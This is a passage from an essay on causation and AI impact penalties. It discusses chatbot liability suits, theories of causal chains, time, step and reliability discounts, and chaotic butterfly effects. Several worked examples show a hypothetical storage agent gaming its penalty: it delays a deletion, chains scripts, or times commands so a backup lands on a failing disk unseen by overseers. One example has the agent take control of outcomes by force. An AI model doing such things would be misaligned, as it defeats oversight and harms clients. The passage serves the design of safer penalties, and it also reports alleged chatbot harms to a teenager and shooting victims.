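Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to simulated characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. Her complaint says that he became addicted to the app, and that a character he was attached to asked him to "come home" moments before his death. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, though with exceptions. Under Hart and Honoré's conditions, this case was hard for the defence because Sewell's act was harder to call free and informed. He was a child,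 a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and the complaint says that many of the characters insisted they were real people.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the suit to continue. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), the court let the wrongful death claim proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The order did not find that the chatbot caused the death, because a court at this stage takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. The defendants had mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the app and that it was not a product. The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial could decide causation.

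The other suit concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, sued OpenAI and the accused, Phoenix Ikner. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

The complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), argues that ChatGPT contributed to the attack by giving Ikner information about his weapons and how to use them, and by failing to recognise from months of conversation that he was planning violence. Joshi says the product should have refused to continue and flagged the conversations for human review. Prosecutors say ChatGPT also advised him on when and where to find the most people, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the suit also accuses the chatbot of having "inflamed and encouraged"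 his delusions, which would make his choice less than fully free.

OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual, publicly available answers that did not encourage harm. It also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has since asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. Its position is that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, as summarised in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. No ruling on that request had been reported by early December 2026.

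The point about public availability relies on a backup cause. If the gunman would have found the same facts with a search engine, the deaths did not depend on ChatGPT's answers, although the answers may still have helped to produce them. The complaint has a similar weakness. It alleges that ChatGPT explained how to use a shotgun, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner used a handgun instead. The advice about the shotgun was therefore probably not a but-for cause of the deaths.

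The point about criminal use relies on the gunman's intervening act, and it is strongest against the claim that ChatGPT supplied information, since an adult who plans a murder normally acts deliberately and knowingly. It is weaker against the claim about missing safeguards. If developers should build safeguards partly because some users are planning violence, then OpenAI is like the decorator who left the door unlocked, and under section 34 the gunman's free choice would not end its responsibility. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI had such a duty and whether better safeguards would have prevented the attack.

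### Can a rule avoid value judgements?

Turner ended his analysis more pessimistic than he began because he saw no value-free way to distinguish a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that acts in some ordinary way before the person decides to break it. Facts can settle some of these cases, but probably not enough of them to base a penalty on.

Deception looks like the easiest to define. A designer with access to the agent's world model could check whether the agent told someone something that the model represents as false. This would catch the lie about the obsolete folder, but not an agent that truthfully says "nobody here has opened this folder for a year" and omits that a client opened it yesterday. A stronger test is whether the employee would have made the same choice knowing everything the agent knew. But the agent may know thousands of things that would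 change the employee's mind, including that a competitor pays better, so someone has to decide which of them the agent should have mentioned.

To test for coercion, the designer could ask whether the agent left the person with worse options than if it had done nothing. Holding someone at gunpoint clearly does. But suppose an employee has lost some files, and the agent offers to restore them only if the employee deletes the client's folder. The employee now has an option they would not have had if the agent had done nothing. If restoring files is part of the agent's job, however, the offer is a threat to withhold something the employee is entitled to.

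Robert Nozick discussed this problem in his essay *Coercion* (1969), using the example of a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day says he will skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. The inaction baseline cannot be used to decide between these comparisons, because it describes what would happen and not what anyone is owed.

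Ordinary influence also becomes harder to excuse as the agent gets better at predicting people's reactions. An agent that can predict how an employee will react to each of a hundred truthful messages can send the one that will lead to the deletion it is aiming for. The agent has not lied or made threats, and the employee has chosen freely in every usual sense. Hart and Honoré's principle works among people partly because they can rarely influence each other so precisely.

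In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a different approach, called path-specific objectives. The designer marks parts of the world that the agent should not use as a means, and trains the agent only on rewards that do not pass through them. If the employee's decisions are marked, the agent gets no reward for the space that the employee frees, so the lie scores 0. The agent is also not penalized for the folder that the employee deletes after an honest report. Reporting alone scores 0.5, and reporting and locking the folder scores 0.3, so the agent no longer has a motive to lie or to lock the folder.

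This rule treats lies and advice alike, so the designer only has to say which variables are human decisions. That is a much smaller judgement than deciding what counts as manipulation. But an agent without a motive to mislead people can still mislead them by accident, and the rule doesn't penalize it for doing so. The agent also has no reason to persuade an employee to make a backup that everyone would want. For an agent that mostly works by advising people, the rule would remove most of the reward for doing the job well, and the designer would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

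## Reducing attribution with distance, chain length and time

A designer who cannot sort an agent's effects by kind of influence could instead give each effect less weight the further it is from the act. This approach, called attenuation, requires no judgement about lies, threats or free choices. The loss of the folder would count almost in full, the lost contract somewhat less, and the dismissal less still. The designer still has to choose a measure of distance, and the main candidates are elapsed time, the number of steps, and how reliably each step leads to the next.

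Attenuation assumes that the deletion was at least a weak cause of the dismissal. Some philosophers would deny this, because they think a cause of a cause is not always a cause.

### Whether causation passes along chains

Lewis defined causation as transitive, so that if A causes B and B causes C, A causes C. He did this partly to deal with preemption. *Causes of causes* (Broadbent, 2010) describes a more general motive. An icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver together cause a crash, but each of these has causes of its own, and Lewis counted those as causes of the crash too. On this view, people leave remote causes out of their explanations because those causes are less interesting. Lewis accepted the consequences, and Hitchcock quotes him as sure that he had caused "ever so many people to die" through long chains of dependence.

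Unwin (2010) warns in *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation* that transitivity makes it hard to avoid concluding that everything causes everything else, because causal chains that we want to keep separate often pass through the same event. In the storage system, every task that uses the disk affects the same queue, so each could count as a cause of whatever happened further down the queue.

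*The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) discusses two counterexamples to the claim that causation is transitive. In one, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. In the other, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left hand instead. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, which caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

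Lewis accepted the same kind of conclusion about the bomb under Suzy's desk, but Hitchcock raises a difficulty for that response. In the two-assassins case, Lewis's chain from the first assassin's shot to the death runs through the bullet in mid-flight, an event nobody mentions, and we have to imagine the bullet vanishing. Yet people see at once that the shot caused the death. The hiker's ducking is a more obvious middle event, but people see no causation from one end of that chain to the other. If causation followed chains, it would be odd for people to miss it when the middle event is obvious, given that they notice it when the middle event is obscure.

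Hitchcock's alternative requires an *active route* from cause to effect. We find one by holding fixed the events that are not on the route, much as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition does. There is an active route from the first assassin to the death, but not from the boulder to the hiker's survival.

A penalty based on the but-for test mostly avoids the boulder problem, because the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Broadbent describes a second kind of counterexample, in which the causal chain seems too long. A man throws a rock and breaks a bottle. He could not have thrown the rock if he had never been born, but his birth does not seem to have caused the breakage. In this case the breakage does depend on the birth, as the traffic jam depends on the deletion.

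Broadbent rejects transitivity, but he thinks anyone who does so must explain why causal links so often "add up". A throw breaks a bottle *by* making the rock hit it. Touching does not work like this, since Ann and Cal can both touch Bob whether or not they touch each other. Broadbent explains the difference by adding a condition that c causes e only if c would not have happened had e not happened. If the hiker had died, the boulder would still have rolled, so under this condition the boulder's rolling did not cause the hiker's survival.

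The longer a chain is, the easier it is to suspect that one of the events might have happened anyway, or that one of the links is not really causal. If the employee had kept the job, the most likely reason is perhaps that the manager was more forgiving, not that the agent left the folder alone. On that reading, the deletion did not cause the dismissal. But length does not matter if every link is tight, as in Broadbent's example of the proverb in which a missing horseshoe nail leads, one loss at a time, to the loss of a kingdom.

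The condition relies on reasoning backwards from effects to causes, which Lewis's theory of counterfactuals normally rules out, and Broadbent does not offer a replacement theory. It also gives only a yes or no, whereas attenuation requires a number. Broadbent's explanation that distance matters because a long chain is likely to have a weak link somewhere is more useful to a designer than the condition.

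### Discounting by time

The simplest discount multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor for each day between the act and the effect. With a factor of 0.99 and a delay of t days, the weight is

0.99^t

A harm on the following day counts for 99% of its size, and a harm 365 days later for about 2.5%.

This rewards the agent for delaying harm. With the usual reward of 0.5 for freeing space and penalty of 1 for losing the folder, deleting it tonight scores −0.5. If the agent instead moves the folder to temporary storage on another system, where it will be erased after a year, it still frees the space tonight, but the penalty falls to about 0.025 and the score rises to about 0.475, even though the client loses the same drawings. Inaction rollouts have the same weakness, since they gave a penalty of only 0.12 for a vase that took 20 steps to break.

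A time discount makes some sense if delay gives people a chance to step in. Suppose that each day there is an independent 1% chance that an employee notices the folder and rescues it. The probability that it is still lost after a year is then 0.99^365, so a weight of about 2.5% is right. But the formula gives the same discount for a store that nobody ever checks.

English criminal law had a time limit of this kind for centuries. A killing counted as murder or manslaughter only if the victim died within a year and a day of the injury. In *R v Dyson* (1908), a father had injured his child in November 1906 and again in December 1907, and the child died in March 1908. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the father's conviction for manslaughter because the judge had told the jury that it could convict him on the 1906 injuries alone.

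The usual explanation for the rule is that early doctors could rarely say whether an old wound had caused a death, so elapsed time served as a rough substitute for proof. Modern medicine undermined the rule. Doctors became much better at tracing a death to an earlier injury, and life support could keep a victim alive past the limit, so an attacker might escape a murder charge. Parliament abolished the rule for England and Wales in 1996, on the Law Commission's recommendation. Prosecutors can now bring a case however long the victim survived, but they need the Attorney General's consent if the victim died more than three years after the injury.

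Tennessee's highest court abolished its version of the year-and-a-day rule in a case where a man died 15 months after a stabbing, and the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001). Prosecutors still had to prove causation after these reforms, but they no longer needed a time limit as a substitute for that proof because better evidence was available. A designer who can estimate how likely an act is to lead to a harm has the same reason to drop a time discount.

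### Discounting by the number of steps

Another rule multiplies the penalty by a fixed weight, say 0.8, for each step in the causal chain. The dismissal is three steps from the deletion: the folder disappears, the company loses the contract, and the manager dismisses the employee. Its total weight is 0.8³ = 0.512. But the system also removes the folder's entry from the file index before the folder is lost. If someone adds a variable for that removal, the chain has four steps and the total weight is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.410, so the penalty falls by a fifth even though the events are the same.

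Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) makes the same point about a shooting. The chain has one step if our only variables are the shot and the death. Adding the damage to the heart, the failure of circulation and the lack of oxygen in the brain gives the chain several steps, but doesn't make the shot any less deadly.

An agent that calculates its own penalty could therefore reduce it by describing its actions in finer detail, whereas under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition it had an incentive to leave variables out. A designer could fix the variables in advance, but the agent could still add real steps. With the same reward of 0.5, deleting the folder directly is one step from the loss and scores 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If the agent instead starts a chain of three scripts, the last of which deletes the folder, the loss is four steps away and the score is 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.09,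 even though the scripts always work and the folder is no safer.

### Discounting by reliability

A link's reliability can be measured by how much the first event changes the probability of the second:

strength of a link = P(second event if we make the first happen) − P(second event if we prevent the first)

Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argues for this difference as the measure of causal strength. Suppose that

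- the deletion raises the probability that the folder is missing from 0.05 to 0.95, a difference of 0.9;
- a missing folder raises the probability that the company loses the contract from 0.1 to 0.9, a difference of 0.8;
- losing the contract raises the probability that the manager dismisses the employee from 0.2 to 0.7, a difference of 0.5.

The weight for the dismissal is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

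This product has a meaning of its own. In a simple chain, where each event affects later ones only through the next, it equals the difference that the first event makes to the probability of the last. To see why, take a chain from X to Y to Z in which each event either happens or does not. Let a₁ be the probability of Y with X, and a₀ the probability of Y without X. Let b₁ and b₀ be the probabilities of Z with and without Y. Since Z can happen either with Y or without it,

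P(Z with X) = a₁b₁ + (1 − a₁)b₀  
P(Z without X) = a₀b₁ + (1 − a₀)b₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(a₁ − a₀)b₁ − (a₁ − a₀)b₀ = (a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

which is the strength of the first link times the strength of the second. For a longer chain, we treat the link from X to Z as a single link and repeat the calculation. In the storage example, the probability of dismissal is 0.63 with the deletion and 0.27 without it, and the difference is again 0.36. Sprenger also treats this property as a possible requirement: one of Sprenger's proofs starts from the condition that causal strength must multiply along a chain.

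The weight therefore stays the same when we describe the same chain in more detail. If we insert the index entry between the deletion and the loss, the strengths of the two new links must multiply to the original link's 0.9, perhaps as 1 × 0.9, so the total stays at 0.36. Relays that never fail multiply the weight by 1, so adding them doesn't reduce the agent's share of the loss. Links can also have negative strength. When an employee is certain to start a mistaken purge, turning off the alert lowers the probability of a block by 1, and a block lowers the probability of the loss by 1. The product is (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the loss is attributed to the agent in full.

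Suppose that the dismissal comes three weeks after the deletion:

| Discount | Weight for the dismissal | With the index entry added to the model | If the same chain takes a year longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 a day | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 a step | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Reliability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36, if every link is as strong as before |

The designer should apply the reliability weight when the agent acts, whether or not the dismissal later happens. If the designer applied the penalty only after an actual dismissal and also multiplied it by 0.36, the agent's expected penalty would be 0.63 × 0.36, or about 0.23, which would discount twice for the same uncertainty.

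Because the product equals an end-to-end difference, the reliability rule is the but-for test applied to probabilities, and it fails in cases of preemption, as that test does. For example, it gives zero weight to deleting a folder that the clean-up job is sure to remove anyway.

### When multiplication fails

Multiplication gives the wrong answer if the first event affects the last by more than one path. In one of Broadbent's examples, a power cut starts a hospital's generator, which keeps the lights on. The power cut raises the probability that the generator runs from 0 to 1, and during a power cut the generator raises the probability that the lights are on from 0 to 1. The product is 1 × 1 = 1, but the lights would also have been on without the power cut, so the end-to-end difference is 0. The product leaves out the direct path, on which the power cut removes the ordinary supply. The boulder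 likewise endangers the hiker directly and protects him by making him duck. With several paths, the designer has to use the whole model to calculate the probability of the outcome with and without the act.

The product also fails if the probability of a later event depends on how an earlier one came about. The *Markov condition* partly rules this out by requiring that, once we know whether the middle event happened, knowing about the first doesn't help us predict the last. Von Sydow, Meder and Hagmayer (2009), in *A Transitivity Heuristic of Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, gave an example with imaginary microbes that change over three phases. Making a first substance raised the probability of making a second from 0.25 to 0.75, and making the second raised the probability of making a third by the same amount. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the microbes that made the first substance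 were no more likely than the others to make the third, because those that went from the first substance to the second were not especially likely to go from the second to the third.

The same thing could happen with complaints from clients. Suppose that renaming folders makes complaints more likely, and complaints are usually followed by cancelled contracts. If only complaints about lost files lead to cancellations, and renaming produces milder complaints, the product would penalize the agent for cancellations it did not make more likely. Separate variables for the two kinds of complaint would correct this, so the reliability rule still depends partly on which variables are chosen.

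The dog bite example shows why the derivation needs events with only two values. The terrorist can press the button with his right hand, with his left hand or not at all. The bite changes which hand he uses, but the explosion depends only on whether he presses, so no single number for the middle event can represent both facts.

### Sensitivity

Woodward's theory helps explain why people connect distance with weaker causation. A causal connection is *sensitive* if it holds in the actual circumstances but would have failed if background conditions had been slightly different, and *insensitive* if it would have held across a wide range of conditions.

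Woodward takes the idea from Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets someone a job, which displaces another candidate, who takes a job elsewhere, and so on. People move to different cities, meet different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children eventually die, so their deaths depend on the letter. Woodward reports that every audience laughed at the claim that the letter caused one of these deaths. A small change would have broken the connection, since the person would never have been born if a great-grandparent had left a bar a little earlier one evening. A shot through the heart at close range, by contrast, kills in almost any ordinary circumstances, and Lewis suggested that killing someone is causing a death by this kind of insensitive connection.

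The counterfactual "with the letter, this person would have lived and died" is extremely fragile. The counterfactual "without the letter, this person would not have died" is secure, because without the letter the person would almost certainly never have existed. Woodward argues that people's judgements depend much more on the fragility of the first counterfactual than on that of the second. The but-for test uses only the second, so it counts the letter as a cause without qualification.

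Long chains are usually sensitive because each link adds conditions that could have been different, but a short connection can be sensitive too. When Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose, the bottle's breaking depends on the scratch only because of the promise. A long connection can also be robust. If a delete command passes through fifty servers and each link has a strength of 0.999, the whole chain has a strength of about 0.95, whereas a discount factor of 0.8 per step would reduce the weight to about 0.00001.

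Measuring sensitivity requires deciding which changes in conditions to consider. Woodward gives small changes more weight than large ones, so for a driver who skids at 60 miles an hour, 55 is a more relevant alternative than 30. Removing something that was there, such as Billy's promise, also seems to him a smaller departure than adding something that was not, such as a steel barrier in front of the bottle. When a causal claim involves people's behaviour, he considers its sensitivity to their choices especially important. Woodward accepts that these judgements vary with context and purpose, and suggests stating which changes one has in mind. For a penalty, the designer could specify the set of conditions in advance, for instance every night in the past year on which the agent might have deleted a folder.

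### How people judge longer chains

Experiments partly support the idea that people care about a causal chain's reliability and not its length as such. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* (Engelmann and Waldmann, 2021) reports three experiments with 1,302 participants that varied the number of events between an action and its outcome and the strength of the links. Participants judged the action more leniently when the chain was longer or the links were weaker, mainly because they thought the outcome was less foreseeable. The effects were small once the experiments controlled for factors that earlier studies had confounded with distance.

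A similar result holds for distance in space. In five experiments reported in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann separated physical distance from things that usually come with it, such as whether the person in need belongs to the same group and how effective help would be. Distance alone did not change how obliged people felt to help.

People sometimes deny that the first event in a chain caused the last, even when they think every link is strong. Johnson and Ahn (2015), in *Causal networks or causal islands?*, asked people to rate each link in everyday chains and then the connection between the ends. People agreed strongly that exercising made someone thirsty and that thirst made her drink a bottle of water, and they accepted that exercising caused the drinking. They also agreed strongly that spicy food made a man drink a lot of water and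 that the water made him need to urinate, but they gave low ratings to the claim that the spicy food made him need to urinate. Johnson and Ahn explain the difference by proposing that people remember some sequences as a single familiar unit and others as separate facts. Two of their five experiments tested standard theories of when transitivity should fail, and those theories could not account for the results.

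Merely mentioning a step can also reduce attribution. *Interpolating causal mechanisms* (Stephan, Tentori and colleagues, 2021) found that people judged a cause weaker when they learned that it worked through an intermediate mechanism than when they heard that it worked directly. Stephan and colleagues think people confuse discovering a step that was always there with adding a new one. This is the same mistake as lowering the attribution from 0.512 to 0.410 after someone mentions the file index.

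People can also overestimate how far the start of a chain leads to its end. Von Sydow and colleagues showed students the microbe data, in which the first and third substances were unrelated, and asked how far one led to the other on a scale from −100 to 100. In the first experiment, with 62 students, those who had also seen the middle phase gave an average of +25, close to the +24 you get by multiplying the strengths of the links. Those who had seen only the first and third phases gave −12. Another group could see all three phases while answering and still gave an average of +17.

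Attribution also depends on what happens in the middle of a chain. *Mediators or Alternative Explanations* (Nagel and Stephan, 2015) reports two experiments, with 139 and 201 participants. When the first event worked through someone's deliberate action, people stopped treating that event as the explanation only if the action broke a norm. Ordinary judgements about chains therefore depend on memory, wording and blame as well as reliability. They give a designer some reason to reduce attribution for unreliable links, but no good reason to reduce it for extra steps.

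### Whose estimate of reliability?

A reliability discount depends on the information used to estimate the probabilities. Suppose that deleting a folder nobody has opened for a year harms a client on one night in twenty. The average gives that harm a weight of 0.05. But the agent may have read a calendar and know that the client needs the drawings in the folder tomorrow. If the penalty uses the average, the agent can choose a night when the deletion is almost certain to do damage, and the weight will still be only 0.05. If the penalty uses the agent's own prediction, the weight will be close to 1.

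Using the agent's predictions for everything brings back the incidental effects. Limiting the penalty to foreseeable harm has the same problem when the agent predicts well. Woodward remarks that a being who knew all the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe would have little use for the idea of sensitivity. Such a being could predict with certainty that a particular letter would lead to a particular death, however fragile the chain. But sensitivity does not depend on what anyone knows, because the chain from the letter to the death would still have broken if the great-grandparent had left the bar earlier.

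One compromise is to use the agent's own predictions for harms that the company's rules exist to prevent, and the average reliability of each causal link for everything else. Knowingly deleting drawings that a client needs tomorrow would then count fully against the agent, but the traffic jam would count for almost nothing, even if the agent could foresee both. The designer would still need an average reliability for every link, and for some links this may be impossible to predict.

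## Chaotic long-run consequences

Causal links that run through the weather are among the hardest to assess. When the agent deletes the folder, the disk's extra activity warms the air around it. That tiny amount of heat could change which town a storm strikes a month later. The agent can't avoid this by choosing a gentler action, because renaming a file warms the air too.

### Sensitive dependence and mixing

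The weather behaves this way because it is chaotic. A much simpler chaotic system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops any whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Each step also doubles the gap between two nearby numbers. Because of this *sensitive dependence* on the starting state, two numbers that start a millionth apart are about 0.13 apart after 17 steps, and soon afterwards one can't be used to estimate the other.

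Now suppose we know only that the starting number lies between 0.300 and 0.301. That range doubles in length at each step, and after 20 steps it has wrapped around the interval from 0 to 1 more than a thousand times. If we cut the interval into 100 equal slices, each slice contains almost exactly 1% of the possible results. A start between 0.400 and 0.401 would give almost the same percentages. Mathematicians call this *mixing*, because it resembles a drop of ink that spreads evenly through a glass of water wherever it lands. For any two roughly described events A and B,

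P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t increases

After enough time, knowing whether A happened no longer helps predict B. An exact change to the starting state still changes the outcome, but knowing only roughly what changed does not alter the forecast.

### The butterfly and the tornado

In 1972 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation* (2025), the philosopher Brett Park argues that the tornado can depend on the flap even though the flap doesn't change the tornado's probability.

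Suppose that the butterfly flapped and the tornado came a month later. With the rest of the atmosphere exactly as it was, only a few of the slightly different ways the butterfly might have flapped lead to a tornado at that place and time. The same is true of the ways it might have stayed still. Park compares the two sets to cookies with sprinkles, where each sprinkle is an exact state that leads to the tornado. Because of mixing, both cookies have the same density of sprinkles, so the tornado is equally probable with or without the flap.

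But the tornado did happen, and a tornado at a given place and time is very rare. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99.99% chance that it would not have occurred without the flap. The flap therefore passes the but-for test for the tornado.

In this argument, we take the result of the flap from what actually happened but estimate the result of stillness from probabilities. Park admits that this asymmetry may feel strange, but replies that we need to look beyond the actual world only when we ask about something that didn't happen. Another possible objection is that a few of the closest worlds without the flap still contain the tornado, whereas Lewis required that none do. Park answers that this standard would make almost every ordinary counterfactual false, since even an ice cube left on a kitchen counter has a minute chance of getting colder.

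The same reasoning applies to nearly any earlier event. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that, by the 56th collision between two oxygen atoms in a box, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would have noticeably changed where they met. Over long enough times, then, nearly every unlikely event depends on nearly every event that came before it. A likely event, such as sunshine in the Mojave Desert, would probably have occurred whatever the butterfly did, although some small changes would have prevented it.

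A sneeze in London just before the tornado also leaves the tornado's probability unchanged, but for the opposite reason, since no change to the sneeze would have stopped the tornado. We therefore cannot distinguish the sneeze from the flap by probabilities alone.

### Did the flap cause the tornado?

Theories of causation disagree about whether the butterfly's flap is a cause. It is not if causes must raise the probability of their effects. Lewis's 1973 theory counts it as a cause, provided we accept that a counterfactual can be true when it is only very probable. On his later theory of causation as influence, practically everything in the atmosphere is causally connected to everything that happens there a month later.

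Park concludes that there is no correct answer. The word "cause" could mean dependence alone, or dependence that people can predict and use. People rarely have to choose between these meanings, because dependence is ordinarily of the second kind. In the butterfly case, the meanings give different answers, because the outcome depends on the butterfly in a way that no one can predict.

The disagreement between theories is weak evidence for this conclusion. Theories also disagree about the folder and the clean-up job, yet people have no doubt that the agent caused that loss. A roulette wheel, which Park lists among systems with similar behaviour, is a better test because only seconds separate the act from the outcome. Suppose a croupier sneezes, spins the wheel a moment late, and the ball lands on 17. A spin on time would very probably have produced another number, but the delay did not change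 the odds. A gambler who had bet on 17 might credit the sneeze with the win, while the casino's manager might say that it made no difference. Each is partly right, and no further fact about the wheel would show which of them understands causation better.

Woodward's idea of sensitivity supports a rival explanation of why people hesitate to mention the flap. It could be a cause whose connection to the tornado is extremely sensitive. This view and Park's differ only over whether to call the flap a cause, not over what happens in the atmosphere. A designer can leave that question open, but still has to choose whether to penalize all dependence or only predictable dependence.

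Tracing the intermediate weather does not avoid the choice. A forecaster can trace a tornado back a few hours to warm air from the Gulf of Mexico and a steep temperature difference. But Park points out that each earlier link needs a more detailed description of the atmosphere, until the explanation relies on details too fine to observe.

### Two ways to subtract

Suppose that a storm will strike one of 100 equally likely places, and that anything the agent does redraws the place. Let X₁ be the place if the agent deletes the folder and X₀ the place if it does nothing. The probability that the storm strikes different places in the two worlds is

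P(X₁ ≠ X₀) = 1 − 1/100 = 0.99

If we instead forecast each world separately and compare the forecasts, we get

½ · Σᵢ |P(X₁ = i) − P(X₀ = i)| = ½ · Σᵢ |0.01 − 0.01| = 0

where i runs over the 100 places and the factor ½ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Both calculations start from the same probabilities. One estimates the difference between the worlds, and the other takes the difference between the estimates.

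In 2012, Stuart Armstrong made an early proposal for limiting an AI's impact. In his setup, an AI writes the code for a second AI, and a random event occasionally erases the code before it can run. A penalty compares the probability of each broad type of future when the code survives with its probability when the code is erased. Armstrong specified that the first AI should estimate both probabilities before subtracting them. If it estimated the difference directly, it would conclude that the difference was large as soon as it suspected that the second AI would change a hurricane's path, even if it couldn't predict the new path.

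The order can determine whether an agent acts at all. In the earlier example, clearing space earned 5 and losing the old folder added a distance of 1. Suppose moving the storm adds a distance of 50. With a penalty on the expected difference between worlds, deleting the folder scores 5 − 1 − 49.5 = −45.5, and even renaming a file incurs a penalty of 49.5. With a penalty on the difference between forecasts, deleting the folder scores 5 − 1 = 4.

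### Cancelling butterfly effects by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, raised a more alarming objection to Armstrong's proposal. A powerful agent might respond to such a penalty by using nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and push the world back towards the path it would have taken without the agent, rather than by staying idle. Yudkowsky added that weighting some features of the world more than others would not solve this.

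The storm example shows why the agent would need so much power. Once it has deleted the folder, it can avoid the penalty of 50 only by making the storm strike the place it would have struck without the deletion. Steering the storm doesn't help if the agent doesn't know which place that was, since any place it picks has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. It would have to measure the atmosphere in enormous detail, calculate where the storm would have gone, and then steer it there.

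A penalty on the difference between forecasts discourages this. If the agent leaves the storm alone, the difference is 0. If it forces the storm to strike one chosen place, the forecast for that place rises from 0.01 to 1 and the other 99 fall from 0.01 to 0, so the difference is

½ · (0.99 + 99 · 0.01) = 0.99

Armstrong and Levinstein later noted that chaos helps such a measure, because an AI that cannot predict something precisely will give it similar probabilities whether or not the AI is active. Naiff and Goel propose more generally that a measure of impact should count only predictable effects. In their example, lifting a finger changes the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so a different person is born. They do not want an AI to consider such effects when it decides what to do.

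A penalty on predictable impact still covers changes to overall weather patterns. If a project would make storms twice as common, the forecasts with and without it would differ, even if nobody could predict where any particular storm would strike. SafeLife follows the same principle by comparing average densities.

### Do unforeseeable consequences cancel out?

Moral philosophers debate a related problem for consequentialism, which holds that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. These seem to include everything that ever follows from the act. In 2000 James Lenman argued that this leaves people with almost no idea which acts are right. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that she will be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even an act as small as lifting a finger can change who is born, and the effects spread through later generations.

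Consequentialists often reply that unforeseeable good and bad consequences are equally likely and so cancel out. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating them as equally likely. He also thought that the foreseeable consequences would be a very weak reason to act if they were only a tiny part of the total.

Hilary Greaves defended the reply in 2016, but only for simple cases. Suppose you are deciding whether to help an elderly person across a road. Either choice might lead to a disaster centuries later, and you have no more reason to expect one from helping than from not helping. The unforeseeable consequences therefore cancel in expectation, although the actual consequences almost certainly do not. The same is true of the storm, where the difference is 0.99 between the worlds and 0 between the forecasts.

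Other decisions lack this symmetry. Greaves discusses donations to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save lives and may also change the size of the future population. There are specific reasons to expect that change to be good and others to expect it to be bad, and it isn't clear how to weigh them. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. Counting only predictable impact does not resolve such cases, because reasonable forecasters disagree about the size of the predicted effect.

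### An agent that predicts better than its overseers

A penalty on predictable impact, like a reliability discount, depends on who makes the predictions. Suppose a storage system assigns each client's backup to one of 100 disks, using a pseudo-random number calculated from the exact time of the last command. One of the disks is about to fail. The overseers think each disk is equally likely to receive a given backup whether or not the agent sends a command, so they forecast no effect from the agent and the penalty is 0.

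An agent that has read the system's code can calculate which moments would send the backup to the failing disk. If it can choose among 300 moments, each with a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The overseers would see an ordinary command at an ordinary time. In the 2018 discussion of Turner's analysis, Krakovna similarly warned that an agent that is not penalized for hard-to-model butterfly effects has an incentive to use them.

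The designer could use the agent's own forecasts instead. Suppose that the agent gives probability q to one disk if it sends the command and the same probability to a different disk if it doesn't, and spreads the remainder evenly over the other 99 disks each time. The difference between its forecasts is

q − (1 − q)/99

When q = 0.01, the agent knows no more than the overseers and the difference is 0. The difference is about 0.49 when q = 0.5, and 1 when the agent can predict perfectly. The penalty now applies to an agent that deliberately picks the failing disk.

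However, it also applies to an honest agent that predicts equally well, since almost any routine command moves the backup to another disk. With 300 moments to choose from, the honest agent could probably find one that leaves the backup where it would have gone anyway. But if the command also affects four other outcomes of the same kind, each moment has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of leaving all five unchanged. The agent would again have to stop acting or take control of the outcomes by force. A penalty on predictable impact therefore avoids Yudkowsky's problem only while the agent predicts poorly.

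A simpler remedy for the disks would be for the system to wait for a random time that the agent can't predict before it carries out each command, so that the agent could no longer choose when a command runs. Nobody can add a random delay to everything an agent might influence, but delaying disk commands would remove one of the easiest ways to exploit hidden regularities.

### How far ahead can anyone predict the weather?

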